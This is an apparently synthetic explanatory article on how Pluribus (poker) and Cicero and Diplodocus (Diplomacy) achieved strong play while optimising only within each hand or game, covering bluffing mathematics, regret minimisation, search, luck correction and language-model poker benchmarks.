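# Superhuman play in poker and Diplomacy by agents without persistent goals

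## What does it mean for a game-playing agent to have no persistent goals?

Pluribus is a computer program that plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most common form of poker. Brown and Sandholm (2019), the computer scientists who built it, tested it against elite professionals, and it won overall. Cicero is a program that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players bargain in ordinary language over who will attack whom. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues at Meta entered it anonymously in an online league in 2022, where it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game (*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*). Neither program gave any weight to what would happen after the current hand or game, even though bluffing and bargaining look like the work of someone with lasting aims.

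A game-playing agent can give its opponents a very strong impression that it has lasting aims. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, including one by Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who worked on Cicero. He played Austria against Diplodocus, another Meta program, in a game without any talking. Diplodocus moved into one of his home territories, which players usually read as an act of war. It then built fleets and kept ordering its units to support his. The support orders had no tactical use, and he took them as an offer of friendship. When Zijlstra started to cooperate and left himself a little open, Diplodocus attacked at once. A person who played like that would have to worry about playing Zijlstra again, but Diplodocus's calculations did not cover future games.

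These programs bear on the claim that competitive advantage requires goals that persist across episodes. The argument is roughly that rivals meet again, and an agent that cares about later meetings will guard its reputation, punish betrayal to deter more of it, and give up small gains now for larger ones later, so it should beat an agent that doesn't care about them. One good counterexample would refute the claim as a strict requirement. A weaker and perhaps more plausible version is that persistent goals help in enough contests for competition to favour the agents that have them. A win at poker is evidence against this version only to the extent that poker resembles the contests one cares about.

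### Episodes, policies and objectives

An *episode* is the stretch of play over which an agent's designers score its success, which is one hand for Pluribus and one whole game for Cicero. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, an agent's policy might be to fold a certain hand 80% of the time and raise with it the other 20%. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, write σ(*I*, *a*) for the probability of action *a* when the player has information *I*. An *objective* is the quantity that the agent's algorithm is designed to make large.

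If *u*ₖ is the agent's score in episode *k*, a *one-episode agent* chooses its actions to maximise only the expected value of *u*ₖ. An agent with a *persistent goal* maximises something more like *u*ₖ + *u*ₖ₊₁ + *u*ₖ₊₂ + …, perhaps with less weight on later terms, so it has a reason to act in this episode for the sake of later ones. "Goal" here doesn't imply desire or awareness. The two kinds of agent behave identically when nothing done in episode *k* can change later scores.

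Where one episode ends and the next begins is partly the designers' choice. *Supplementary Materials for DeepStack*, which accompanied the release of an earlier program for two-player poker, presents a match as a repeated game whose aim is to win as many chips as possible over all the hands together. In the Pluribus experiments every player began every hand with $10,000, and Brown and Sandholm could therefore treat each hand as a separate sample. The two descriptions fit together better than they seem to. When the stacks reset, the total for the match is just the sum of the hands, and the only thing that can link one hand to another is what the players learn about each other. (In a tournament, where chips carry over, a program that looked only at the current hand would be solving the wrong problem.)

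A one-episode agent remains one even when it is trained on many episodes. Pluribus learned by *self-play*, playing a great many simulated hands against copies of itself, and its policy draws on all of them. But training scored each hand only by its own result, so Pluribus has no reason to lose chips in one hand for the sake of the next.

### What can carry over from one episode to the next

When people say that an agent "persists", they usually don't distinguish between its policy, its memory of opponents, an identity that others recognise, and its objective. These are probably hard to tell apart because a human professional has all four.

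A professional who plays the same poker game most nights has the same policy from one night to the next. Her skill doesn't change, and she bluffs about as often in the same spots. She also remembers the other players, such as the man on her left who gives up whenever someone bets big on the last card. The regulars remember her too, and if they think she is cautious, they fold more readily when she bets. She also has a persistent goal, because she cares about what she earns over the year. That goal can lead her to accept a loss one night to earn more later, for example by calling a bet she expects to lose so that the table stops trying to push her around.

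A player can lack any one of these and still have the others. On the last night before she retires, the professional still remembers everyone and the regulars still know her, but she has no reason to invest in her image. If she moves to an anonymous website, she loses her reputation but still cares about the year's earnings. Memory is especially easy to mistake for a goal. A player who uses notes on last week's hands to win more tonight has memory across episodes, but may care only about tonight.

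Pluribus used the same policy in every hand and had no memory of opponents. Brown and Sandholm state that its strategy does not adapt to the tendencies it observes and that it does not know who its opponents are. In the experiment that seated five professionals with one copy of the program, they did not disguise which player was Pluribus, and each human kept one alias throughout, so the professionals could study the program and one another over 10,000 hands. The professionals were also paid between $0.40 and $1.60 a hand, depending on their performance over the whole experiment. The humans therefore had everything on the list, while Pluribus had only a fixed policy and an identity that let its opponents use what they learned about it.

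Cicero likewise came to each game with a policy from earlier training. The inputs that Bakhtin and colleagues list for its dialogue model include nothing from previous games. They are the current game's messages and orders, the board, the planned moves, the game's settings, and a skill rating, which the team fixed at the top level so that the program would imitate better players. According to the paper's table of scores, 45 of Cicero's 82 opponents played it at least twice, and two of them played it eleven times. But players could not see one another's usernames during play, so a player whom Cicero had crossed in one game had little chance of taking revenge in the next.

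Cicero still had an aim within each game. A full league game ran from the fictional year 1901 to the end of 1908, with sixteen rounds of negotiation, one each spring and autumn. Cicero judged positions with a *value function*, an estimate of the final score each player can expect from a given position. A program built this way can accept a worse position now for a better one three years later. Zijlstra saw Diplodocus do something similar when, as England, it abandoned its entire homeland, later fought its way back in and finished the game in a very strong position. But Cicero had no stake in the next game. If its designers had scored it on a whole league season, the season would have been the episode, and Cicero would have had a reason to consider its reputation in the same sort of calculation.

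### The rules of the two games

A game of Texas hold'em consists of hands that last a few minutes each. Before the deal, one player must put $50 into the pot (the small blind) and the next player $100 (the big blind), so there is always money to win. Every player then gets two private cards, and the first of four betting rounds begins. A player can *fold* and drop out of the hand, *call* by matching the highest contribution so far, or *raise* by going above it. "No-limit" means that a raise can be anything up to all the money the player has. Three shared cards go face up before the second round, one more before the third and a last one before the fourth. If all players but one fold, the remaining player takes the pot. Otherwise, the pot goes to the player who can form the best five-card hand from their two private cards and the five shared ones. The blinds then move one seat over and the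 next hand starts.

A bluff is a bet on a weak hand that aims to make stronger hands fold. It can make sense even if the players never play another hand. As Brown and Sandholm point out, if a player bets in a given situation only when holding the best possible hand, opponents will know to fold every time, and the best hand will win very little. Betting on some weak hands as well gives opponents a reason to call, so the strong hands win more. Opponents might know the player's habits from earlier hands, but they don't need to, because they can reach the same conclusion by working out what a sensible bettor would do.

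Diplomacy is played on a map of Europe with 75 regions, 34 of which are *supply centres*. Seven players, each representing a country, try to control as many centres as they can, because centres determine how many armies and fleets a player may keep. A player who holds 18 wins outright. On each turn a unit can hold, move to a neighbouring region, *support* another unit or, if it is a fleet, carry an army across water. Support decides most fights. If a German army moves from Munich into Burgundy against a single French army, the move fails because equal strength means a standoff. If an Italian army in Marseilles supports the move, Germany has a two-to-one advantage and takes Burgundy.

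In Diplomacy, a unit can support another player's unit, and players can rarely get far alone, so they have to make deals. Before each turn they talk privately, in pairs, about anything they like. Their promises aren't binding. All seven players then submit their orders simultaneously, so Germany learns whether Italy kept its word only after it can no longer change its own orders.

Most games end without an outright winner. In the league that Cicero joined, each player's share of the points was then proportional to the square of their number of centres:

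score of player *i* = *C*ᵢ² / (*C*₁² + … + *C*₇²)

Suppose the players finish with 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 centres. The squares add up to 238, so the leader gets 100/238, or 42%, and the runner-up gets 27%. The leader has 25% more centres than the runner-up but 56% more points, so even close allies have a motive to turn on each other late in the game.

Diplomacy also has a version without talk, called "no-press" or "gunboat" Diplomacy, in which players submit only orders and can signal to each other only through their moves. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) presents Diplodocus, an agent built for this version.

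### Zero-sum games, and why two players are a special case

In a *zero-sum game*, the players' gains and losses add up to zero. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Rock-Paper-Scissors is a zero-sum game if a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. If Ann picks each option with probability ⅓, Bob's expected score from Rock is ⅓·0 + ⅓·(−1) + ⅓·(+1) = 0, and Paper and Scissors also give him 0. Bob can't do better than break even on average, and neither can Ann if Bob plays the same way, so this pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. If Ann always played Rock, Bob could switch to Paper and win every time.

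In a two-player zero-sum game that favours neither side, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Suppose Ann and Bob both play equilibrium strategies, so each expects zero. By definition, Bob can't do better by switching to another strategy, and since whatever he gains Ann loses, she can't fall below zero. This holds however well Bob remembers her and however many games he plans ahead. In more complex games Ann will often win, because real opponents make mistakes that lower their expected winnings. The guarantee counts against the strict claim about persistent goals for this class of games, because a fixed policy that ignores past and future games can't lose on average to anybody. Such a policy may still win less than a player who spots a weak opponent's habits and exploits them.

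The guarantee fails when a third player, Carl, joins the game. In equilibrium, Bob still can't gain by switching strategies, but his switch can now hurt Ann, because what she loses can go to Carl. Players may also choose strategies from different equilibria, and the combination may not be an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Three players are in equilibrium when they stand 120 degrees apart, which they can do in infinitely many ways. Ann might work out the equilibrium with stands at 0, 120 and 240 degrees and take 0, while Bob works out the one at 30, 150 and 270 and takes 30. Each has correctly played an equilibrium strategy, but they are only 30 degrees apart.

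Six-player poker is zero-sum, and so in effect is Diplomacy under the scoring above, since the shares always add up to 100%. But both games have more than two players, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed for a program that consistently beats strong humans rather than for an equilibrium. Self-play alone was enough to produce one, possibly because, as Bakhtin and colleagues suggest, poker gives players few chances to cooperate. Self-play alone worked less well in Diplomacy. Bakhtin and colleagues report that DORA, an earlier program that learned the no-talk game this way, was superhuman in a two-player version but played poorly in the seven-player game with anyone but copies of itself, because it had learned ways of cooperating that nobody else used. For games with more than two players, the case for one-episode agents therefore has to rest on experiments, some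 of which support stronger claims than others.

### How strong each program proved to be

Cicero's developers claim that it plays Diplomacy at a human level, and they describe the best work on the version without talking, including Diplodocus, as expert-level. Dharna and colleagues introduce both programs as superhuman, but only Pluribus, which plays poker, has been shown to be.

| Program | Game | Test | Level shown | Source |
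|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluribus (2019) | Six-player no-limit Texas hold'em | 10,000 hands with five professionals at the table, and 10,000 in which one professional faced five copies | Superhuman | Brown and Sandholm |
| Diplodocus (2022) | Diplomacy without talk | 200 games with 62 human participants; two versions took the top two average scores among those who played more than two games | Very strong, expert-level | Bakhtin and colleagues |
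| Cicero (2022) | Full Diplomacy | 40 league games against 82 people; top 10% of those who played more than one game | Human-level | Bakhtin and colleagues |

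## How does Pluribus win at poker by optimising one hand at a time?

Pluribus has to bluff to beat professionals, and a bluff can be profitable within a single hand. Bluffing may well also help in later hands, which is how people often explain it: a player caught with a weak hand will get called later, when she has a strong one.

### Why bluffing pays within one hand

Suppose Ann and Bob are the last two players in a hand and all five shared cards are face up. The pot holds *P* dollars. Ann has either a hand that is certain to win or one that is certain to lose, and Bob can't tell which. She can check (decline to bet), in which case the better hand takes the pot. Or she can bet *B* dollars, and Bob must call or fold.

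Let *q* be the share of Ann's bets that are bluffs. If Bob folds, he neither wins nor loses anything more. If he calls, he wins the pot plus Ann's bet when she is bluffing and loses *B* when she isn't, so a call is worth on average

*q*(*P* + *B*) − (1 − *q*)*B* = *q*(*P* + 2*B*) − *B*

This is zero when *q* = *B*/(*P* + 2*B*). If Ann bluffs less than that, Bob should always fold, and her strong hands win only what was already in the pot. If she bluffs more, Bob should always call, and her bluffs lose money.

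Ann can do the same sum for a losing hand. Checking earns her nothing. If Bob folds with probability *f*, a bluff wins *P* when he folds and loses *B* when he calls, so it is worth

*fP* − (1 − *f*)*B* = *f*(*P* + *B*) − *B*

This is zero when *f* = *B*/(*P* + *B*). If Bob folds more often, Ann should bluff with every losing hand, and if he folds less often, she should never bluff. At equilibrium with a pot-sized bet, a third of Ann's bets are bluffs and Bob folds half the time. With a bet of half the pot, a quarter of her bets are bluffs and he folds a third of the time.

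To see what the bluffs are worth, suppose the pot holds $100, Ann can bet $100, and she has the winning hand half the time. Over four typical hands, she bets her two winners and one of her two losers, so a third of her bets are bluffs. If Bob always folds, she wins $100 three times. If he always calls, she wins $200 twice and loses $100 once. Either way she makes $300, or $75 a hand. If she never bluffed and Bob always folded, she would make only $50 a hand. Bluffing therefore earns her an extra $25 a hand, all of it from the current hand.

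Even if Ann told Bob in advance how often she bluffs, he couldn't use the information, because calling and folding would cost him the same on average.

The balance depends on all the hands a player could hold and their probabilities, which poker players call a *range*. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (Wang, Beardsell et al., 2026) explains that a player may bet a weak hand so that their bets don't all come from strong hands, but check a somewhat better hand because it can win at the showdown without a bet. Ann's range contains only winning and losing hands, so two equations are enough to find the balance. Six-player poker has cards still to come, several opponents and hands of every strength, so Pluribus has to find its frequencies by trial and error.

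### A smaller version of the game

No-limit hold'em has far too many situations for a computer to work through individually. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) therefore left out most of the possible bets and grouped similar situations together, a technique called *abstraction*.

The rules allow a bet of any whole number of dollars from $100 to $10,000, but a bet of $201 is almost the same as one of $200, so Pluribus considers only between one and fourteen raise sizes at a time, each a fraction of the pot. Brown and Sandholm picked the sizes by hand, guided by which ones earlier versions had used. In the precomputed policy, the first raise on each of the last two betting rounds can only be half the pot, the whole pot or all the player's remaining chips. The simplified game still has 664,845,654 possible betting sequences, of which training reached about 414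 million.

Some hands can be grouped without losing any information. Before any shared cards appear, the two and six of spades are worth as much as the two and six of hearts, and such symmetries leave only 169 different starting hands. By the last betting round there are more than 2.4 billion different situations, even after the program has merged the equivalent ones. For each round after the first, Brown and Sandholm sorted the situations into 200 groups and had the program learn a single policy for each group, so a nine-high straight and a ten-high straight might fall into the same group. On the second round a group holds 6,434 situations on average, so its policy is bound to be crude, and Pluribus has to refine it during play.

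### Learning from regret

Pluribus learned its policy with *Monte Carlo counterfactual regret minimisation*. "Monte Carlo" means the program samples simulated hands instead of going through all of them. "Counterfactual" refers to the actions a player didn't take. An action's *regret* is a running total of how much better it would have done than the policy at the time.

At first all six simulated players act at random. In each iteration the program selects one player, deals a hand and plays it out with the current policy in every seat. It then goes back over the selected player's decisions and calculates what each alternative would have earned, including whatever choices would have come after it. The program can do this because it has the policies of all six players, which nobody has at a real table. If *v*(*a*) is the value of action *a* in situation *I*, and *v* is the average value under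 the current policy, the update is

*R*(*I*, *a*) ← *R*(*I*, *a*) + *v*(*a*) − *v*

The program then gives each action a probability in proportion to its regret, counting negative regrets as zero. If no action has positive regret, it makes them all equally likely.

In this invented example, a player must fold, call or raise in a situation new to the program. An opponent has weak cards in the first simulated hand and strong cards in the second. Earnings are in dollars, counted from the moment of the decision.

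| | Fold | Call | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Earnings in the first hand | 0 | 60 | 120 |
| Regret after the first hand | −60 | 0 | 60 |
| New probability | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Earnings in the second hand | 0 | −30 | −90 |
| Regret after the second hand | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| New probability | 20% | 40% | 40% |

In the first hand, the policy earns $60 on average. Raising would have earned $60 more, so the program switches to raising every time. In the second hand, this new policy loses $90. Folding would have saved all $90, and calling $60. After adding these amounts to the earlier totals, the program mixes all three actions. In Ann and Bob's game, the same procedure would eventually produce a strategy that, averaged over the iterations, bluffs with a third of its bets and folds in half of its responses, without anybody supplying the formulas.

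The calculation stops at the end of each simulated hand and returns the number of chips the player won or lost. A bluff therefore stays in the policy after training only if it helps win chips in the hand where it occurs.

In two-player zero-sum games, the average policy over all iterations converges to a Nash equilibrium, but this isn't guaranteed with six players. Brown and Sandholm could rely on a weaker result for every finite game, which is that in the limit, the procedure does as well on average as the best single fixed policy would have done against the same opponents. Those opponents are other copies of the program, so the result is little evidence of how the policy will do against professionals.

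Two changes made training faster. Early iterations are mostly noise because every player is still acting almost randomly, so the program gave them less weight. If 100 iterations counted equally, the first would make up 1% of the total, but weighting each iteration in proportion to its number reduces that to about 0.02%. In 95% of iterations, the program also skipped actions with very bad records. Brown and Sandholm suspect that the weighting made training about three times as fast and that changes to the skipping roughly doubled the speed, but they couldn't test each change against humans.

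The resulting policy is called the *blueprint*. Computing it took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core-hours, which would have cost about $144 at 2019 cloud prices. Pluribus learned without human examples. During training it tried "limping", entering a pot by just calling the big blind, and gradually dropped it, in line with professional opinion, except in the small blind's seat. But it often opens a betting round with a bet after only calling in the previous round, which is a mistake according to poker folklore.

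### Searching during a hand

Pluribus normally plays the first betting round straight from the blueprint, which is detailed enough for that round. On later rounds it searches for a better policy for its current situation. Chess programs do something similar when they look a few moves ahead and estimate how good each resulting position is. The chess method fails in poker, and Brown and Sandholm use Rock-Paper-Scissors to show why.

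Suppose Ann picks first in Rock, Paper, Scissors and hides her choice until Bob picks. Ann looks one move ahead and assumes Bob will choose each option a third of the time. Rock, Paper and Scissors then all have a value of zero, so always choosing Rock seems as good as anything else. But if she always chooses Rock, Bob can switch to Paper and win every time. The value of the position after Ann's move depends on how often she chooses each option, and a single number for each position can't capture that.

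Pluribus gets around the problem by letting the players change their behaviour at the point where the search stops. Each player still in the hand chooses among four *continuation strategies* for the rest of it. One is the blueprint, and the other three are versions of it biased towards folding, calling or raising. To make the folding version, the program multiplies the probability of folding by five and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 100%. If the blueprint folds 20% of the time, calls 50% and raises 30%, the folding version folds about 56%, calls 28% and raises 17%. The players can also mix the four strategies. If a plan has Pluribus bet only its strong hands, the simulated opponents can respond by folding more often, so the plan earns little and the search moves away from it.

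In an earlier two-player program by the same researchers, only the opponent could choose among continuations, which made the program too cautious. In Pluribus, the searching player can choose too. According to Brown and Sandholm, stopping the search early was the most important of their improvements and probably cut the computing resources needed by at least five orders of magnitude. The search stops early only when it begins in the first round, or in the second round with more than two players still in. Otherwise it runs to the end of the hand, but never beyond it.

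Pluribus also estimates which cards each player holds. There are 1,326 possible pairs of private cards, and it starts by treating them all as equally likely. After each betting round, it updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule. If its policy would raise 90% of the time with one pair and 10% with another, a raise multiplies the odds of the first pair relative to the second by nine. Pluribus has no access to its opponents' policies, so it assumes that they play as it would in their place. It therefore takes into account what a player has done in the current hand, but doesn't adjust for how often that player tends to bluff.

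Before it acts, Pluribus works out what it would do with every hand it could hold, given how it has played so far. Only then does it look up the action for the hand it really has. For example, if it missed a flush on the last card, it also works out what it would do if it had made the flush. This lets it balance how often it bluffs against how often it would make the same bet with a strong hand.

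Opponents can bet amounts that Pluribus hasn't considered. If a professional bets $150 when Pluribus has prepared only for $100 and $200, it usually adds the new bet to its model and searches again from the start of the betting round. During play, Pluribus runs on two ordinary processors, without graphics chips, and takes about 20 seconds a hand when playing against itself. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips.

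### The matches against professionals

In the main experiment, five professionals at a time played against one copy of Pluribus for 10,000 hands over 12 days. Thirteen professionals took part, each of whom had won more than $1 million at poker. They usually played four tables at once and completed about 180 hands an hour, with no time limit on decisions. The organisers asked them not to collude or use strategy software while playing. Because the stacks reset before each hand, nobody could protect a lead or build up chips to pressure the others in later hands.

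Pluribus won 48 mbb/game after an adjustment for luck, with a standard error of 25 mbb/game. The big blind was $100, so 48 mbb/game is $4.80 a hand.

In another experiment, one professional faced five copies of Pluribus. Chris Ferguson, who won the World Series of Poker Main Event in 2000, and Darren Elias, who holds four World Poker Tour titles, each played 5,000 hands on their own schedule. Each received $2,000 for taking part, with another $2,000 for whoever did better. Pluribus beat them by an average of 32 mbb/game, with a standard error of 15. The copies couldn't team up on purpose because none had information about who was in the other seats.

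In the table below the 95% intervals follow from the unrounded win rates and standard errors.

| Match | Hands | Pluribus's win rate (mbb/game) | Standard error | One-tailed *p* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five professionals, one Pluribus | 10,000 | 48 | 25 | 0.028 | −1 to 97 |
| One professional, five copies | 10,000 | 32 | 15 | 0.014 | 3 to 62 |
| Elias alone | 5,000 | 40 | 22 | 0.033 | −3 to 83 |
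| Ferguson alone | 5,000 | 25 | 20 | 0.107 | −14 to 65 |

Ferguson lost less than Elias, but luck could easily explain the difference. Brown and Sandholm suggest that Ferguson's more conservative style may also have helped, since he tended to fold in difficult situations he didn't recognise.

### How the researchers took out the luck

Luck affects no-limit poker so much that 10,000 hands would normally be far too few to measure skill reliably. The researchers reduced this effect with a technique called AIVAT, which corrects each result for lucky and unlucky events whose probabilities they know.

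For example, Pluribus might have a one in four chance of completing a flush with the last card. The program estimates that it will win $900 on average if the flush comes and lose $100 if it doesn't. Before the card is dealt, its expected winnings are therefore ¼ × $900 − ¾ × $100 = $150. If the flush comes, that expectation rises by $750, so AIVAT subtracts $750 from whatever Pluribus goes on to win. If the flush doesn't come, the expectation falls by $250, so AIVAT adds $250. The corrections cancel out over many hands, since a quarter of $750 equals three quarters of $250. They would still cancel out if the estimates of $900 and $100 were wrong, but bad estimates would remove less of the luck.

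The technique also corrects for Pluribus's own random choices. If the program bets, having assigned that choice probability σ(bet), AIVAT takes the result of the hand, subtracts the estimated value of betting and adds the average estimated value of all the options, weighted by their probabilities. Because Pluribus calculates a policy for every hand it could hold, AIVAT can also estimate how each would have done in the same spot, which removes some of the luck of the deal. It can't make these corrections for the humans because the probabilities of their choices are unknown.

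Brown and Sandholm report that AIVAT reduces the variance by a factor of about nine, which makes the standard error about three times smaller. Without it, the standard error in the main experiment would have been roughly 75 mbb/game, and a win rate of 48 would have been very weak evidence that Pluribus was better than its opponents. For the matches between one human and five copies of Pluribus, they also replayed each hand with Pluribus in the human's seat, as a control, and compared the two results.

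### How much the results prove

The *p*-value of 0.028 means that if Pluribus had no real advantage, luck alone would produce a result at least this good in about 28 out of 1,000 experiments. The test was one-tailed, so it counted only luck in Pluribus's favour. A two-tailed test would double the figure to about 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. A one-tailed test is reasonable here because the question was whether Pluribus was better than the humans, but it is a lenient standard for such a strong claim.

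The evidence is much stronger when the two experiments are considered together. They used different professionals, and both results favoured Pluribus. If the experiments are treated as independent and combined with a standard formula (adding the two test statistics and dividing by √2), the one-tailed *p*-value for no advantage in either format is about 0.002. This is good evidence that Pluribus was a winning player at these tables, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain. The professionals in the main experiment played 13 more hands than planned, and including those would have raised Pluribus's win rate from 47.7 to 50.9 mbb/game.

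It is also unclear whether Pluribus was better than each of the humans, because its win rate measures how it did against the table as a whole. The researchers estimate that the professional who played the most hands (9,121) won about 142 mbb/game, with a standard error of 86. That is higher than Pluribus's win rate, but the error is so large that we can learn almost nothing from the comparison, and the researchers warn against drawing conclusions about individuals. "Superhuman" should therefore mean that the program beat groups of elite professionals on average.

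Playing five copies of Pluribus against one human is in one respect an easier test for the program than playing one copy against five humans. Pluribus learned in games where every seat followed Pluribus's own policy, and with five copies at the table, five of the six seats still do. A policy can do very badly among players who follow a different one, as DORA did in Diplomacy. Pluribus still won against five humans, even though it couldn't count on any of them to play as its training assumed.

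### The humans could study Pluribus, but it couldn't study them

Unlike Pluribus, the professionals could carry what they learned about the other players from one hand to the next. At the typical pace, the professional who played 9,121 hands would have needed about 50 hours, which is a lot of time to look for a weakness in an opponent that never changes. They also had a reason to look, because their pay depended on their performance. If a lasting stake and a memory of opponents were enough to beat a one-episode agent, the professionals had a decent chance of doing so in this format.

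There are two reasons not to read too much into this. Pluribus was barely involved in most of the hands a professional played, so 9,000 hands at its table gave them much less experience against it than the number suggests. The incentive to study was also modest. The researchers paid each player $(1 + 0.005*X*) a hand, where *X* is the player's adjusted win rate in mbb/game, within limits. Someone who played 5,000 hands and improved by 50 mbb/game, a large improvement, would have earned $1,250 more, which isn't much to people who have won millions.

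Twelve days may also have been too short to find Pluribus's weaknesses. Brown and Sandholm mention that programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II beat top players at first, but that humans learned to beat them with more experience. They think this may be because the programs' training methods don't guarantee an equilibrium. Pluribus has no such guarantee in six-player poker either. Professionals with a few months, more money at stake and software to analyse its play might have found something to exploit.

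So the matches count against the claim that an agent must have persistent goals to win a competition of this kind. They don't measure how much such goals help, because the humans and the program also differed in other ways. Pluribus could work out a balanced policy for its whole range in seconds, which no human can do, and this may have outweighed anything the professionals learned about it. A test of the value of memory or of a longer-term aim would have to add it to Pluribus and change nothing else.

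### Language models at the poker table

Pluribus can only play poker. General-purpose language models such as GPT-5.5 can discuss poker strategy fluently, but in 2026 they were still losing to specialised programs. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) measured the size of these losses in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*. Their company, GTO Wizard (short for "game-theory optimal"), sells training tools to poker players and has built a program that learned by self-play to approximate a Nash equilibrium. The program had already beaten Slumbot, the winner of the last annual computer poker championship, held in 2018, by 194 mbb/hand over 150,000 hands.

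Each language model played 5,000 two-player hands against it, with stacks reset to 200 big blinds before every hand and AIVAT used to remove luck from the results. The best of them, GPT-5.3, lost 160 mbb/hand. GPT-4, which is almost three years older, lost 1,362 mbb/hand, about twice as much as a player who always folds. Provost and colleagues put a strong professional's win rate at around 50 mbb/hand.

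Some of the losses came from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 mistook cards of different suits for cards of the same suit, or the reverse, in about 2% of its hands. A more interesting failure was that the models mostly looked for the best action with the two cards they held and didn't consider their range, meaning all the hands they might have held in the same situation. When the opponent opened with a raise, for example, GPT-5.3 raised again only with its very best hands and called with almost everything else. An attentive opponent can fold to that second raise and lose very little, just as if Ann bet only when she was sure to win.

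The benchmark probably understates this weakness because GTO Wizard's program doesn't adjust to its opponents. A model loses to it by choosing bad actions, but not by choosing good actions at the wrong frequencies, just as always picking Rock doesn't lose on average to someone who picks at random. An opponent that learned the models' habits could presumably win more.

Expert advice considerably reduces language models' losses at poker. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) presents a set of rules that classify the situation, select the relevant advice and narrow the choice to a few reasonable actions, from which the language model chooses. The rules cover about 60 betting patterns and 23 classes of hands, and they limit how many bets a hand of a given strength should make or call. In tests against the GTO Wizard program in April and May 2026, GPT-5.5 lost 132 mbb/hand with an ordinary prompt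 (standard error 25) and 57 with the rules (standard error 21). A program that always took the first action the rules allowed, without a language model, also lost 132, so the combination lost less than half as much as either part alone. With the rules, Claude Opus 4.6's loss fell from 204 to 80.

Advice about frequencies seems to help too. Wang and colleagues drew up rules from more than 250 million decisions by a poker solver, a program that computes near-equilibrium play, and gave them to language models in eight configurations. The average distance between the models' action probabilities and the solver's fell by about half. The experiment measured agreement with the solver, not money won. In August 2026 Wang and colleagues still cited GPT-5.3's result as the best in the original benchmark, although GPT-5.5 had by then done somewhat better in tests by Li and colleagues. Newer models may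 well do better still. None of these scores can be compared directly with Pluribus's 48 mbb/game, because they come from two-player games against a different opponent.

In the contests with GTO Wizard's program, lasting goals gave neither side an advantage. The benchmark's prompt told each model that its sole objective was to maximise its expected winnings, and Li and colleagues started a new conversation for each hand. The models lost because they played individual hands worse. *Game Arena* (2026), which describes a competition between language models that includes two-player poker, gives a reason for this kind of instruction. Without it, a model might reasonably play too cautiously to protect its bankroll, and its results would then hide how well it can play. Such caution is sensible for a professional who has to be able to play again next week, but it can only lose the model money in a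 format where everyone's chips are restored before each hand.

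## How does Cicero negotiate when it plans only the current turn?

Cicero starts each turn by predicting what people would do, looks for a move that does well against that prediction, and then discusses the move with the other players. It repeats this calculation on the next turn, and accounts for the rest of the game only through an estimate of the final score. Cicero couldn't learn Diplomacy without human data, as Pluribus learned poker, because a Diplomacy player needs allies and a program that plays only against itself is unlikely to discover how human allies cooperate.

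### Why self-play fails with human allies

Suppose England has an army in Belgium, and France and Germany each have an army next door and want to force it out. Either can take Belgium with the other's support, but a support order has to name the exact move it supports. The attack succeeds if one of them attacks and the other supports that attack. If both attack or both support, England keeps Belgium. Each of the two successful arrangements is an equilibrium, since neither player gains by changing orders alone. A program that plays only with copies of itself can settle on one arrangement and never learn the other. When it then plays with a human who expects the other arrangement, the attack fails.

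The best evidence that this happens comes from DORA, a program that learned the no-talk game purely by self-play. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) first tested it in a two-player version, France against Austria, where nobody needs an ally. DORA scored 78% over 26 official games, after an adjustment for luck, even though its opponents were top human players who could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand.

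In the seven-player game, one copy of a program played against six copies of another, so an equal share of the points would be one seventh, or 14.3%. SearchBot is an older program that learned from human games.

| One copy of | Six copies of | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |

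The two versions of DORA in the last two rows had probably learned incompatible ways of working together. They came from the same method and differed only in their random starting point, yet each did badly among copies of the other. Weak tactics can't explain that, since both versions would have the same weakness. The first two rows are weaker evidence because they could mean that DORA is a strong player held back by the other players.

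Starting from human play helps a lot. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained a program that always took its candidate moves from a model of human play and used self-play only to improve its judgement of positions. It scored 36.3% against six SearchBots but 3.2% against six DORAs, so it had become better only at Diplomacy with players who behave roughly like people.

Negotiation makes the problem worse, because two copies of a program could develop a code that works well for proposing attacks, but nothing would lead them to develop English.

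### Diplodocus against humans

Diplodocus still learns by self-play, but its training penalises it for straying far from human play. Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions, Diplodocus-High and Diplodocus-Low, in a no-talk tournament alongside DORA and BRBot, a program trained to maximise its score against imitations of human players. The two versions are named for the range of penalties used in training, and High stayed closer to human play.

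The researchers recruited 62 people, from beginners to experts, through mailing lists and a Diplomacy website. Each of the 200 games had six humans and one program, all anonymous. The humans knew that one of the players was a program but not which country it was playing. Turns lasted five minutes. From 1909, each game had a 20% chance of ending at the start of each year, rising to 40% in 1913, so nobody could be sure which turn was the last. The contractor who ran the games ended many of the first 80 or so too early. The researchers paid the humans by the hour rather than by results, to discourage collusion.

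| Program | Games | Average score | Standard error | Rank among the 43 participants with at least five games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% | 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% | 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% | 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% | 3 | 32 |

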